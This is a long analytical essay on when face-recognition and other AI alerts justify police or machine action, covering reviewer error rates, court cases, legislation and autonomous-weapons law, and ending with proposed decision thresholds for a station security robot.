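The second reviewer must not know the first reviewer's answer, because a supervisor who sees a colleague's "same" before signing off adds hardly any new evidence. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group already recommends this kind of blind check, according to Yuen, and the EU's AI Act has a two-person rule for some biometric searches.

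Giving reviewers enough time is harder. In the test where examiners did no better than students after two seconds, they did better after thirty. But in thirty seconds a man at the station walks about 40 metres. An officer can keep him in sight during the review, but holding him for it would already be a stop. If there are only two seconds for review, as there might be when a weapon is involved, the decision to act should not rely on the review to make the match reliable.

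Reviewers also need the power to refuse. When the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson to his brother, officers doubted the match but questioned him anyway. A refusal should stop the action without the reviewer having to prove that the match is false, and only new evidence should reopen the case. If reviewers have to explain every refusal but no acceptances, accepting becomes easier than refusing.

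### Lineups of photographs

Showing a reviewer plausible faces of people known to be innocent alongside the suspect's can protect an innocent suspect, as fillers do in a witness lineup, because a mistaken reviewer may pick one of them instead. Yuen asked 541 students to compare images from crime videos with either one mugshot or six, of which at most one showed the culprit. When the culprit was absent from the six, 59 percent chose someone. How many of those choices would have fallen on an innocent suspect depends on how fair the lineup is.

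| Procedure | Right person accepted | Innocent suspect accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 83% | 20% | 4.2 |
| Six photographs, all equally plausible | 65% | 10% | 6.5 |
| Six photographs, about three of them plausible | 65% | 23% | 2.8 |
| Six photographs, all of suspects | 65% | 59% | 1.1 |

With a perfectly fair lineup, 85 percent of the suspects chosen were the right person, compared with 82 percent for single photographs. Research assistants had tried to build fair lineups, but choices clustered on about three of the six faces. If the innocent suspect was one of those three, only 74 percent of the suspects chosen were the right person, a worse result than for single photographs.

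When a face search produces a suspect, the fillers in the reviewer's lineup should come from the same search results, as they should in a witness's lineup. The police force should also count how often reviewers choose a filler. If they almost never do, the fillers may look too unlike the culprit to protect an innocent suspect.

The students identified far fewer of the right people with a fair lineup. Missing more of them may be acceptable when the next step is an arrest, but probably not when it is only a question in the street.

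### How review changes the probability of a correct match

Suppose a reviewer catches 70 percent of false matches and wrongly rejects 10 percent of true ones. The reviewer then accepts 90 percent of true matches and 30 percent of false ones, so an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3. A rejection has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or one seventh.

Of every 17 alerts at the station, 7 were right and 10 were wrong. On average, the reviewer would accept 6.3 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones, so 68 percent of accepted alerts would be right. The table gives this percentage for other starting points from earlier examples.

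| Match | Before review | If the reviewer accepts | If the reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate from a search of 10 million photographs | 4% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Alert at the station | 41% | 68% | 9% |
| Alert from Corsight's software, 1 in 1,000 passers-by on the watchlist | 84% | 94% | 43% |
| Alert in London | 99.5% | 99.8% | 97% |

After review at the station, the match is strong enough for a stop, if a stop requires a probability of 50 percent, but not for detention, which requires 91 percent. A second reviewer with the same error rates would raise the probability to 86 percent if the two made their mistakes independently, but two reviewers, like two witnesses, would probably share some mistakes. If the second reviewer rejected only 30 percent of the false matches that the first had accepted, and 5 percent of the true ones, the probability would be 74 percent.

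When alerts are nearly always right, review can do more harm than good. Of the 2,077 alerts in London in the year to September 2025, this reviewer would stop action on 7 of the 10 false ones and about 207 of the 2,067 correct ones. This is worthwhile only if acting against the wrong person is about 30 times as bad as missing the right one. Review might be justified before using force likely to cause injury, but would be hard to justify before a brief stop. A reviewer who wrongly rejected only 1 percent of true matches would stop action on about 21 correct alerts, which would change this calculation. A rejection could also lead to a milder action, such as asking the person for their name, instead of letting them go.

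### Checking that review works

The 70 percent figure is invented, so a force needs to measure its own. The most direct way is to plant false matches among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. White and colleagues similarly suggested that passport offices could plant known true matches to find out how many their staff miss. A police force needs to plant both kinds, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every false match.

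The false matches planted to test reviewers should be pairs of lookalikes that the system itself has confused, because random strangers would be too easy to tell apart. Reviewers must not be able to recognize the planted matches, and the system must block any action on them. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted matches could have a true rate of 46 to 88 percent, while for one who catches 70 of 100, the range is 60 to 79 percent. Planting false matches regularly might also keep reviewers alert by making such matches less rare.

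The share of matches that reviewers refuse is easier to collect, but it is hard to interpret without an expected value to compare it with. With the error rates in the example, a reviewer at the station should refuse about 45 percent of alerts, and one in London about 10 percent. A reviewer at the station who refuses only 2 percent is probably approving alerts without checking them. A sudden rise in refusals may come from a batch of bad watchlist photographs rather than a change in how reviewers work.

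Decision times can show that a reviewer isn't really checking matches. Hua and colleagues cite studies in which people took five or six seconds to compare two faces without time pressure. A reviewer who makes most decisions in one second has hardly compared the faces. A long decision time is weaker evidence that the reviewer did compare them, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

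Two blind reviewers can also agree often without being accurate. If each accepts 95 percent of matches at random, they will agree about 90 percent of the time. Reviewers who do examine the matches can still agree on a mistake. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that examiners agreed with one another more than super-recognizers did, although both groups were highly accurate. It is more useful to measure how often the second reviewer catches a planted false match that the first accepted. If that rate is close to zero, the second reviewer adds delay and almost no protection.

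These measurements should change what the force does with a match. If the catch rate at the station fell from 70 to 40 percent, an alert the reviewer accepted would be right only 51 percent of the time, which is barely enough to justify a stop.

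## What the law requires between a match and an action

A police force can choose to test its software, confirm its matches and check its reviewers, but the law requires much less. In the United States, the starting point is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable seizures and allows warrants only "upon probable cause" (quoted in Luckett, 2025). American courts are still deciding how this applies to face matches, and one of the clearest answers came from Kentucky in November 2026.

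### Osorio v. Kilmer

In 2024, police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio over an allegedly fraudulent cheque that someone had presented at a bank. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he was somewhere else at the time. He then sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. The lawsuit alleges that Kilmer relied on facial recognition alone to identify Osorio as the person who presented the cheque.

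Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case. He claimed qualified immunity, which shields officials from many claims for damages unless the plaintiff shows a violation of clearly established law, and argued that Osorio had not shown one. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech, he found that the Constitution forbids arresting someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that they committed a crime. He also saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have got his warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio as the suspect.

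The case is at an early stage. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true, so Osorio still has to prove them. Kilmer can raise immunity again later, and the ruling doesn't bind other judges.

How much corroboration is enough also remains open. Porcha Woodruff brought a similar lawsuit against a Detroit officer and lost in August 2025. The carjacking victim had picked her from a photo lineup after the face search (Insurance Journal, 2025). The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) had argued on her side that a lineup based only on a search result is suggestive, meaning that it steers the witness towards the suspect. Her lawyer said he would appeal. Michigan and Kentucky are both in the Sixth Circuit, so that federal appeals court could decide both whether a match needs corroboration and whether a lineup like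 Woodruff's provides it.

The lineup may have added very little evidence. In the earlier example of a lookalike among ordinary fillers, a witness's choice raised the probability that the match was correct only from 20 to 33 percent. If that is enough corroboration, police can satisfy Meredith's rule without learning much about whether they have the right person.

### Green v. San Francisco

A federal appeals court had already dealt with a similar mistake involving a number plate. One night in 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of the plate on Denise Green's Lexus, and the misread number belonged to a stolen truck. The camera's picture was too blurry to read, and the officers in the car radioed the alert to others without checking the plate. A sergeant then pulled up behind Green at a red light but didn't read the whole plate, although he could have. Officers stopped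 her, pointed guns at her and handcuffed her before they found the error.

The trial judge ruled for the city, but in 2014 the Ninth Circuit reversed and sent the case back. It held that a jury could find that police had no reasonable suspicion for the stop, that the stop amounted to an arrest without probable cause, and that the force was excessive. The officers had been trained to verify an alert before acting on it. As in the Angela Lipps case, one group of officers passed on a result and the next assumed that someone had checked it.

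An officer can check the software's match by reading the plate, which takes seconds and exposes nearly every misread, so this is worth doing before almost any stop. Faces have no equivalent check, because an officer who looks again at two similar faces may repeat the software's mistake. A duty to "verify" therefore protects a driver whose plate was misread much better than it protects someone with a lookalike.

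### Rules about confirmation

Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams in June 2024 goes further than most rules because it also restricts lineups. Detroit police may not arrest someone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a match followed by a lineup. They may put the matched person in a lineup only if independent and reliable evidence links that person to the crime. The settlement also requires training and an audit of earlier cases in which police used facial recognition to get a warrant, and a court can enforce it for four years.

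Woodruff was arrested in 2023, before these rules existed. Detroit has since dropped the procedure that led to her arrest, but a federal judge found that she could not recover damages for it. A settlement can require more than the Constitution does, but it covers only one city and eventually expires.

Several states have enacted a weaker rule. Under a Maryland statute that took effect in October 2024, a match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, and the supporting evidence must be independently obtained. That should exclude a detective's own comparison of the two photographs, which is how police in Maryland "confirmed" the match to Kimberlee Williams before the law existed. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

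Other rules leave the officer to decide what counts as corroboration. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's *Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2023) says that a match does not establish probable cause and that the investigator must find "other corroborating evidence". Police departments in Kentucky must have a policy before they use facial recognition, but they don't have to adopt this one.

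A written rule may not prevent an arrest. In Reno, police arrested Jason Killinger in 2023 after a casino's system matched him to another man, although Killinger was carrying identification in his own name. His complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, says the arresting officer has since testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and that there was none.

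### Numbers in the rules

The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* let the State Police use only algorithms that had scored at least 98 percent "true positives" in a NIST test, with "minimal" differences between demographic groups. LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022) shows the same requirement for local police, and the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) applied it to state-approved algorithms.

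The 98 percent is a true recognition rate, so it limits how often the software misses someone. Wrongful arrests come from false matches, and the statute sets no maximum rate for those. In the earlier search of 10 million photographs, raising the recognition rate from 90 to 98 percent would raise the probability that a candidate is the culprit from 4.3 to 4.7 percent. An algorithm also had to reach 98 percent on only one relevant set of photographs, which could be much clearer than a still from a security camera.

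The State Police provision was due to expire on 1 July 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows that the accuracy requirement for campus police lapsed on that date. Kentucky's model policy also calls for a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but it has the placeholder "INSERT % HERE" instead of a figure.

Britain's College of Policing chose the more useful rate. Its guide figure of one false alert per 1,000 passers-by limits how many innocent people the cameras flag, but whether an alert justifies a stop also depends on the base rate. If 1 passer-by in 1,000 is on the watchlist and the system recognizes 70 percent of the people on it, the false alert rate has to be below about 1 in 1,400 for most alerts to be right, and below about 1 in 14,000 for alerts to be 91 percent likely to be right, which was the example for detention.

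None of these rules sets a minimum probability that the match is correct. The US Supreme Court has refused to turn probable cause into a percentage, and legislators have instead set error rates or used words such as "corroborating". One practical reason is that the probability changes from one street to the next, so a legislature can't write it into a statute as it can a test score. It could, however, require each police force to estimate the probability for its own deployments and publish the result. Without such a requirement, the same rule applies to a database candidate with a 4 percent chance of being the culprit and to a London alert that is more than 99 percent likely to be right.

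### Two reviewers under the EU's AI Act

The most demanding rule on human review is Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act. It bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric system's identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to police, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a government can drop the second reviewer in the settings where a false match is most likely to lead to detention.

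The rule will not apply until 2 December 2027. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the duties for this class of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Two reviewers help most when the match is already fairly strong. With the error rates assumed earlier, and if the reviewers sometimes make the same mistakes, their agreement would raise the probability that an alert at the station is correct from 41 to 74 percent. For a candidate from the search of 10 million photographs, the probability would rise from 4 to about 15 percent, still far too low for an arrest. Shared mistakes would also limit the benefit of Kentucky's model policy, which has two examiners and then a supervisor, because all three look at the same pair of faces.

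### What police must tell the judge

A judge who reviews a warrant application can stop a wrongful arrest only if the applicant describes the evidence honestly. Kimberlee Williams's case shows how a search result can be restated as an identification before it reaches a judge. The ACLU (2026) quotes a memo that the bank's investigator sent to a Maryland detective in March 2020. The investigator wrote that someone using facial recognition software had "suggested" Williams, and in the next sentence that a comparison of photographs "resulted in the identification of Williams". The detective therefore knew about the software, but the court did not.

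An Ohio judge has thrown out evidence over an omission in a warrant application. Police investigating a killing ran a search with Clearview AI, which returned several possible matches, including Qeyeon Tolbert. They got a warrant to search his home and found a gun that they said was the murder weapon. NACDL's *State v. Tolbert*, a case summary from an association of defence lawyers, says the detective presented the match to the judge as a positive identification and didn't mention the software. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that the trial judge excluded what police had found and that prosecutors appealed.

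A disclosure rule that applied only to false matches would be useless, because judges see a warrant application before anyone knows whether the match is right. A real drawback is that if police were right about the gun, the match may have been correct, and the ruling could help a guilty man.

Courts assess such omissions under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court case, by asking whether the warrant would still be valid if the application had included the missing facts. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) lists the facts it alleges were missing in Robert Dillon's case: the poor quality of the image, the licence plate search, the distance from his home, his denial, and physical features that differed from the suspect's. If the list is accurate, a careful judge would probably not have signed the warrant.

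Virginia's statute barred police from using a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application. The aim was to make them find other evidence, but when that evidence is a lineup, the rule could keep the judge from learning that software chose the suspect. The judge may then give the witness's choice as much weight as one from a fair lineup. A safer rule would make police disclose the search and forbid the judge to count it in favour of the arrest.

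### Immigration officers and the phone match

US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and search government records for their faces. In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told the news site 404 Media that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had said the agency treats an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they had also told the committee that an officer may disregard a birth certificate showing the person is an American citizen. In January 2026 the same site reported testimony that the app had returned two different wrong names for a woman detained in Oregon.

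The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has defended the app as lawful and subject to privacy oversight, and says that it uses a high match threshold. A high threshold makes false matches rarer but doesn't justify ignoring other evidence. Suppose a match is 99 percent likely to be right, and the person then produces a birth certificate that contradicts it. If 30 percent of wrongly matched people would have such a document with them, but only 1 percent of correctly matched people would have a forged or borrowed one, the probability that the match is right falls to 77 percent, which is too low for detention by the standard used earlier.

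The record can also be wrong. An immigrant who has become a citizen may match an old file perfectly, and no match threshold can detect that the file is out of date. The department adopted a directive in 2023 against using a face match as the sole basis for enforcement action. If Thompson's account is right, ICE does nearly the opposite, and Killinger's arrest in Reno shows what such a practice can lead to.

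### Bans and limits on live recognition

The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for particular missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it first. Even then, nobody may rely solely on the system's output to make a decision with adverse legal effects. These rules have applied since February 2025.

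Legislators wrote the limits mainly to protect privacy, but the limits should also make alerts more reliable. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of specific people they are looking for, which favours a short watchlist and a place where those people are likely to be. Under those conditions, even an ordinary system's alerts can be very likely to be right, as the example of the single expected suspect showed.

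Britain has no statute specifically about police facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the force's policy left officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. In effect, equality law requires British police to test their systems but does not set a maximum error rate.

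Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a similar challenge to the Metropolitan Police's newer policy and lost in the High Court in 2026. Their case was about whether the policy limited officers' discretion clearly enough, so the judgment doesn't establish how sure an officer must be before stopping someone like Thompson. The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025. Until Parliament passes one, the figure of 1 in 1,000 remains guidance.

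*The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) recommends requiring a warrant in the United States. Requiring one before every face recognition search would limit searches to identify protesters who aren't suspected of a crime, but it would have prevented few of the known wrongful arrests. In most of those cases, police were investigating a real crime and had a picture of a suspect, so a judge would probably have approved the search.

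### Which rules would have stopped the known arrests

| Rule | Known wrongful arrests it would probably have prevented |
|---|---|
| At least 98 percent true recognition (Virginia) | None that anyone can identify |
| No arrest on a match alone (*Osorio*) | Those of Osorio and Killinger, and perhaps Christopher Gatlin |
| Independent evidence before any lineup (Detroit) | Most of the eight that followed a lineup |
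| Two separate reviewers (EU) | Uncertain, since officers often agreed with the false match |
| Full disclosure to the judge | Osorio's, and probably those of Dillon and Kimberlee Williams |
| No purchase or use by the department (Virginia campus police since July 2026) | Few of those in which someone else ran the search |

The last row depends on how the ban is worded. Virginia's campus police may not "purchase or deploy" the technology without a statute that authorizes it. Fargo's detectives neither purchased nor deployed it when they accepted Lipps's name from West Fargo, and neither did the Maryland detectives who received Williams's name from a bank. Unless a ban also covers results that come from outside the department, police can keep using the software through others.

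Rules that only classify a match as a lead have the weakest record. Florence and Jacksonville Beach both had such a rule when their officers made the arrests. *Osorio* adds the threat of a lawsuit, which may make detectives more careful, but a lawsuit comes after the person has been jailed. Detroit's rule works earlier, because a detective can't conduct a lineup without independent evidence.

Even Detroit's rule doesn't require police to look for evidence that the match is wrong. A statute could require a detective to ask where the matched person was at the time of the crime, make reasonable efforts to check the answer, and include the result in the warrant application. It would need an exception for emergencies, but most of the known arrests came months after the crime.

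## When the machine itself stops, restrains or shoots

Most rules about face matches are written for cases where a person decides what to do next. A barrier, a robot or a weapon could act by itself within a second of a camera capturing a face. Acting that fast could stop a wanted man from getting away, but no officer would have a chance to notice that the system had matched the wrong person.

### What changes without an officer

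When a machine acts in a second, nobody has time to review its decision. Armies face the same time pressure. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may find targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

Robots that share software and a watchlist are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a rail company runs 200 such robots, and one photograph on the watchlist closely resembles an innocent commuter. If one robot matches him to it, the others probably will too. In the test of Corsight's software, a single volunteer set off about five alerts in ten walks. A commuter who passed four robots a day and triggered alerts that often would be stopped about ten times in a working week, while the company's average false alert rate still looked excellent. A human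 officer who had stopped him once would recognise him the next day. To do the same, the robots would need a shared list of people whom staff had cleared, which would require the company to store an innocent man's face.

If a man says the police are looking for his brother, an officer can also ask for his name and a bank card, which a robot can't do unless a person is listening through its microphone. The robot may also frighten people into behaving suspiciously. Many innocent people would run from a machine chasing them, so running is poor evidence that the match is right.

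Finally, an officer can loosen his grip when someone cries out in pain, but a machine does so only if its designers gave it a sensor to detect the cry and a rule for responding to it. Neither can reverse a shot after firing it.

### Machines that already act on people

Some machines already keep people out based on a face scan. Automatic border gates stay shut if a traveller's face doesn't match the passport photo, and an officer then takes over. Around 2020, some Jacksons convenience stores in Portland, Oregon, kept their doors locked at night until a camera had checked the customer's face.

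Security robots mostly watch and report. New York police tried one, Knightscope's K5, in the Times Square subway station from September 2023. It filmed passengers but had no weapon, and the city said it would not use face recognition. The Chinese company Logon Technology makes a ball-shaped patrol robot, the RT-G, which has face recognition and can fire a net and tear gas, according to press reports from 2024. None of those reports describes it netting anyone because of a match.

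Automated sentry guns can find people on their own. South Korea has tried one, the SGR-A1, near its border with North Korea, and officials have said a soldier decides whether it fires. In Ukraine, a drone operator often picks the target on a screen, and the drone then steers itself over the last stretch, where jamming may cut its link to the operator.

Weapons that choose their own targets exist too, but there is little public evidence of how people have used them. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones and other weapons programmed to attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that any of these weapons had killed anyone in that mode. Activists say drones that can strike independently have been used in a few conflicts but not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*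 (2026).

No public record documents a machine that has seized, injured or killed someone because of a face match alone. The weapons in these reports select a category of target, such as a vehicle or a person in a certain area. There is therefore still time to set the conditions for acting on identity before machines begin to do so. The best evidence about what goes wrong comes from systems that send people to respond to an alert.

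### The Baltimore County alert

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software, which searches school camera footage for guns, reported that he might be holding one. Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news site, that minutes later police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the Doritos bag. Three of his friends say in a lawsuit that officers also handcuffed and searched them.

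According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026). Maryland's inspector general for education found that several things had triggered the software, including Allen's hand movements and the way light reflected off the object he was holding.

According to the inspector general, Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts they passed on to the schools over two years, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, at most about 1 in 2,500 of the original flags required one. Not all the others were false alerts, because some were replica guns or objects worth a closer look. But if the software had called the police directly, nearly all of its calls would have been unnecessary.

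Omnilert's staff forwarded the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a representative of the county police had reviewed the images and correctly cancelled it. Under the procedure in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a cancelled alert requires no further action.

Cancelling the alert did not stop the police response, because the alert had gone to 15 people, including the school's principal, who was supposed to receive it only for information. The principal opened the link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the picture. On a phone, doing that could hide the cancellation message, according to the inspector general's findings in The Banner. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because school was over for the day. The police department had helped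 to cancel the alert, but it sent armed officers in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", and the first arrived at 7:23. That description did not mention the software, the doubt about the alert or its cancellation.

Omnilert and the school district both said the technology had worked as intended. Allen, who saw the image, disagreed and told The Banner, "It looked like a bag of chips." The company and the district may be right that the review worked, but the cancellation was only another message, and anyone who still had the original picture could restart the response.

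The district retrained its staff, which helps only if all 15 recipients remember the rule while looking at what may be a gun. *Omnilert Litigation*, a Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law page about the lawsuit its lawyers filed for the four students in November 2026, proposes stronger measures. The dispatch system would log cancellations automatically, dispatchers would check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers would be told that the call began with an AI alert. The first two measures would probably have stopped this response in the six minutes after the principal's report.

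Making Omnilert's gun-detection software less sensitive would make it more likely to miss real guns. The company faces a lawsuit alleging that its system missed a handgun before a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025.

### The rule of doubt in war

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian to treat them as one (Article 50). Under Article 57, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is one. The treaty also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

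Article 50 doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. If any doubt were enough, nobody could attack anyone. When Britain joined the treaty, it declared that the presumption applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his own troops. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is stricter about precautions, but accepts that a soldier can't be as certain as a criminal court and must be as certain as he reasonably can be in the circumstances.

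The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, whose Article 50 requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. The Defense Department's law of war manual used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. The department revised the manual in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are lawful targets. This moved the American position much closer to Article 50, though "indicates" could mean anything from a suspicion to near certainty.

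American policy on autonomous weapons has the same gap. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for most weapons that select their own targets, approval by senior officials. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended must stop or prompt an operator for new instructions. But the directive doesn't set a minimum certainty for identifying targets, ban weapons that target people, or require a person to approve each target.

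The 2012 version also prohibited a weapon on an unmanned vehicle from choosing its own targets when the link failed, if it was the kind that attacks only targets a person has chosen. Under that rule, a drone in Ukraine that lost its link could finish attacking the vehicle its operator picked, but could not look for another.

### Whether to put a number on doubt

In 2007 the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" that would let a robot use lethal force only if the estimated probability that the target is a combatant exceeds a set threshold. Below that threshold, the robot must look for more information. He argues that a robot can wait in situations where a frightened soldier can't, because it doesn't need to protect itself.

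The lawyer Geoffrey Corn has suggested a sliding standard instead, based on the American law of searches and arrests. A commander would need more information to attack in a counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians, than to attack a conventional army. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss also let the required certainty vary, but they reject a fixed number. They ask what a reasonable attacker would do, given the value of the target, the danger to civilians and the risk of waiting. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, objects to setting any such standard, because he thinks the law requires human judgment that no calculation can replace.

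A human attacker can apply the reasonable-attacker test without stating a percentage, but a machine's designers have to set some threshold before it will fire. Schmitt and Schauss are right that one number would not suit every attack, but someone still has to choose a number for each attack by an autonomous weapon. Arkin's threshold works only if the robot's estimates are accurate, and their accuracy depends on where the robot is. In a town where one adult in a hundred is a fighter, if a classifier correctly identified 99 percent of fighters and 99 percent of civilians, half the people it labelled as fighters would be civilians.

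### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an account of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak early in the war it listed as many as 37,000 people as suspects. They said the army approved its wide use after a check of several hundred cases found it right about 90 percent of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

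The Israeli army denies this. It says that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that analysts independently verify that each target is lawful. No public investigation has settled which account is right.

If the officers' account is accurate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly identified, though the army did not attack everyone on it. By the formula for the required probability, acting at 90 percent means treating the killing of a wrong person as nine times as bad as missing a militant, the same ratio that American judges apply to a criminal conviction. The review would have done little to catch such errors, because checking that the target is male exposes only those that involve women, and the errors the officers described included men who shared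 a militant's name and nickname or had his old phone.

### Banning or regulating machines that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons from targeting people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning any autonomous weapon that a person's presence or proximity can trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, but only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) also wants binding rules and asked governments to begin negotiating them in November.

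The ICRC's best argument is about a person's status. The organization finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon used against people would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at significant risk. Unlike a tank, a soldier may surrender from one minute to the next, and greater certainty about who he is wouldn't show that he had. The ICRC also expects these weapons to spread to policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. Many people object even to accurate ones. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that they reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

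The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules. The United States has long argued that existing law already covers these weapons, that commanders exercise judgment when they decide where and when to use one, and that better sensors could spare civilians whom a tired or frightened soldier would shoot. If machines did make fewer mistakes, more innocent people would die under a ban.

ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) answers that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair warning about promises of precision, but people chose most of the targets in those wars, so it can't show how autonomous weapons would compare. Showing that would require tests in realistic conditions of how often such a weapon mistakes a civilian or a surrendering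 soldier for a target, and no government has published any. Until one does, the ICRC has the stronger case on weapons that target people, because those who want to use the weapons are the ones who could supply the evidence.

On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the agreement does not specify whether the rules will be binding. The 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the rules.

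ThePrint reports that the draft the experts had prepared would require "context appropriate human judgment and control". It would also require a weapon's functions for identifying and selecting targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The draft does not ban targeting people, and it no longer includes a clause that limited these weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature. Like Article 50, it leaves whoever builds or uses the weapon to decide how much certainty is required.

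### A gate for a security robot

A railway company that wants to put a robot in a station can set stricter conditions than any of these rules do. Suppose the robot may send an alert, follow a person, lock an exit for a minute or restrain someone. Suppose also that the watchlist has 18,000 images, 1 passer-by in 1,000 is on it, and the software performs as Corsight's did in the National Physical Laboratory's test.

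How sure the robot must be depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Sending an alert is about as harmful as asking a question, so a 9 percent probability that it has the right person is enough. If losing a wanted man is twice as bad as trailing an innocent one through the station, the robot must be at least 33 percent sure before it follows someone.

A locked exit also traps everyone else who wants to leave, whether or not the match is right. Let *H* be the harm that an action does in either case, with *A* the cost of acting against the wrong person and *B* the cost of missing the right one. Acting is then better only when

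p > (A + H) / (A + B)

For a brief stop, *A* and *B* might both be 1. If the lock delays 20 other people and each delay does 0.02 units of harm, *H* is 0.4 and the required probability rises from 50 to 70 percent.

*H* also applies to restraint, because injuring a man wrongs him even if there is a warrant for his arrest. Suppose *A* is 10, as for detention, *B* is 1 and an injury does 100 units of harm. If one hold in 200 injures someone, *H* is 0.5 and the robot needs to be about 95 percent sure of the person's identity.

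| | Alert | Follow | Lock an exit | Restrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required probability | 9% | 33% | 70% | 95% |
| Lowest match score | 55 | 55 | 63 | None is enough |
| Confirmation | None | One "same" from a reviewer | Two separate "same" answers | Evidence other than the face, and a check that the warrant is valid |
| Probability reached | 17% | 38% | 82% | 82% before the other evidence |
| Who decides | The robot | A control-room reviewer | Two reviewers | An officer who is present |
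| Time limit | Expires after 2 minutes without an answer | 5 minutes | 60 seconds | The robot never starts |
| What cancels it | "Different" or "cannot tell" | The same, or staff clearing him | The same, a fire alarm or the release button | Not applicable |
| If the link fails | The robot deletes the alert | It stops following | The door opens | Not applicable |

The probabilities reached are for the lowest range of scores at which each action is allowed. They are based on the reviewers assumed earlier, who make some of the same mistakes as one another. The company would have to replace all these figures with measurements from its own station.

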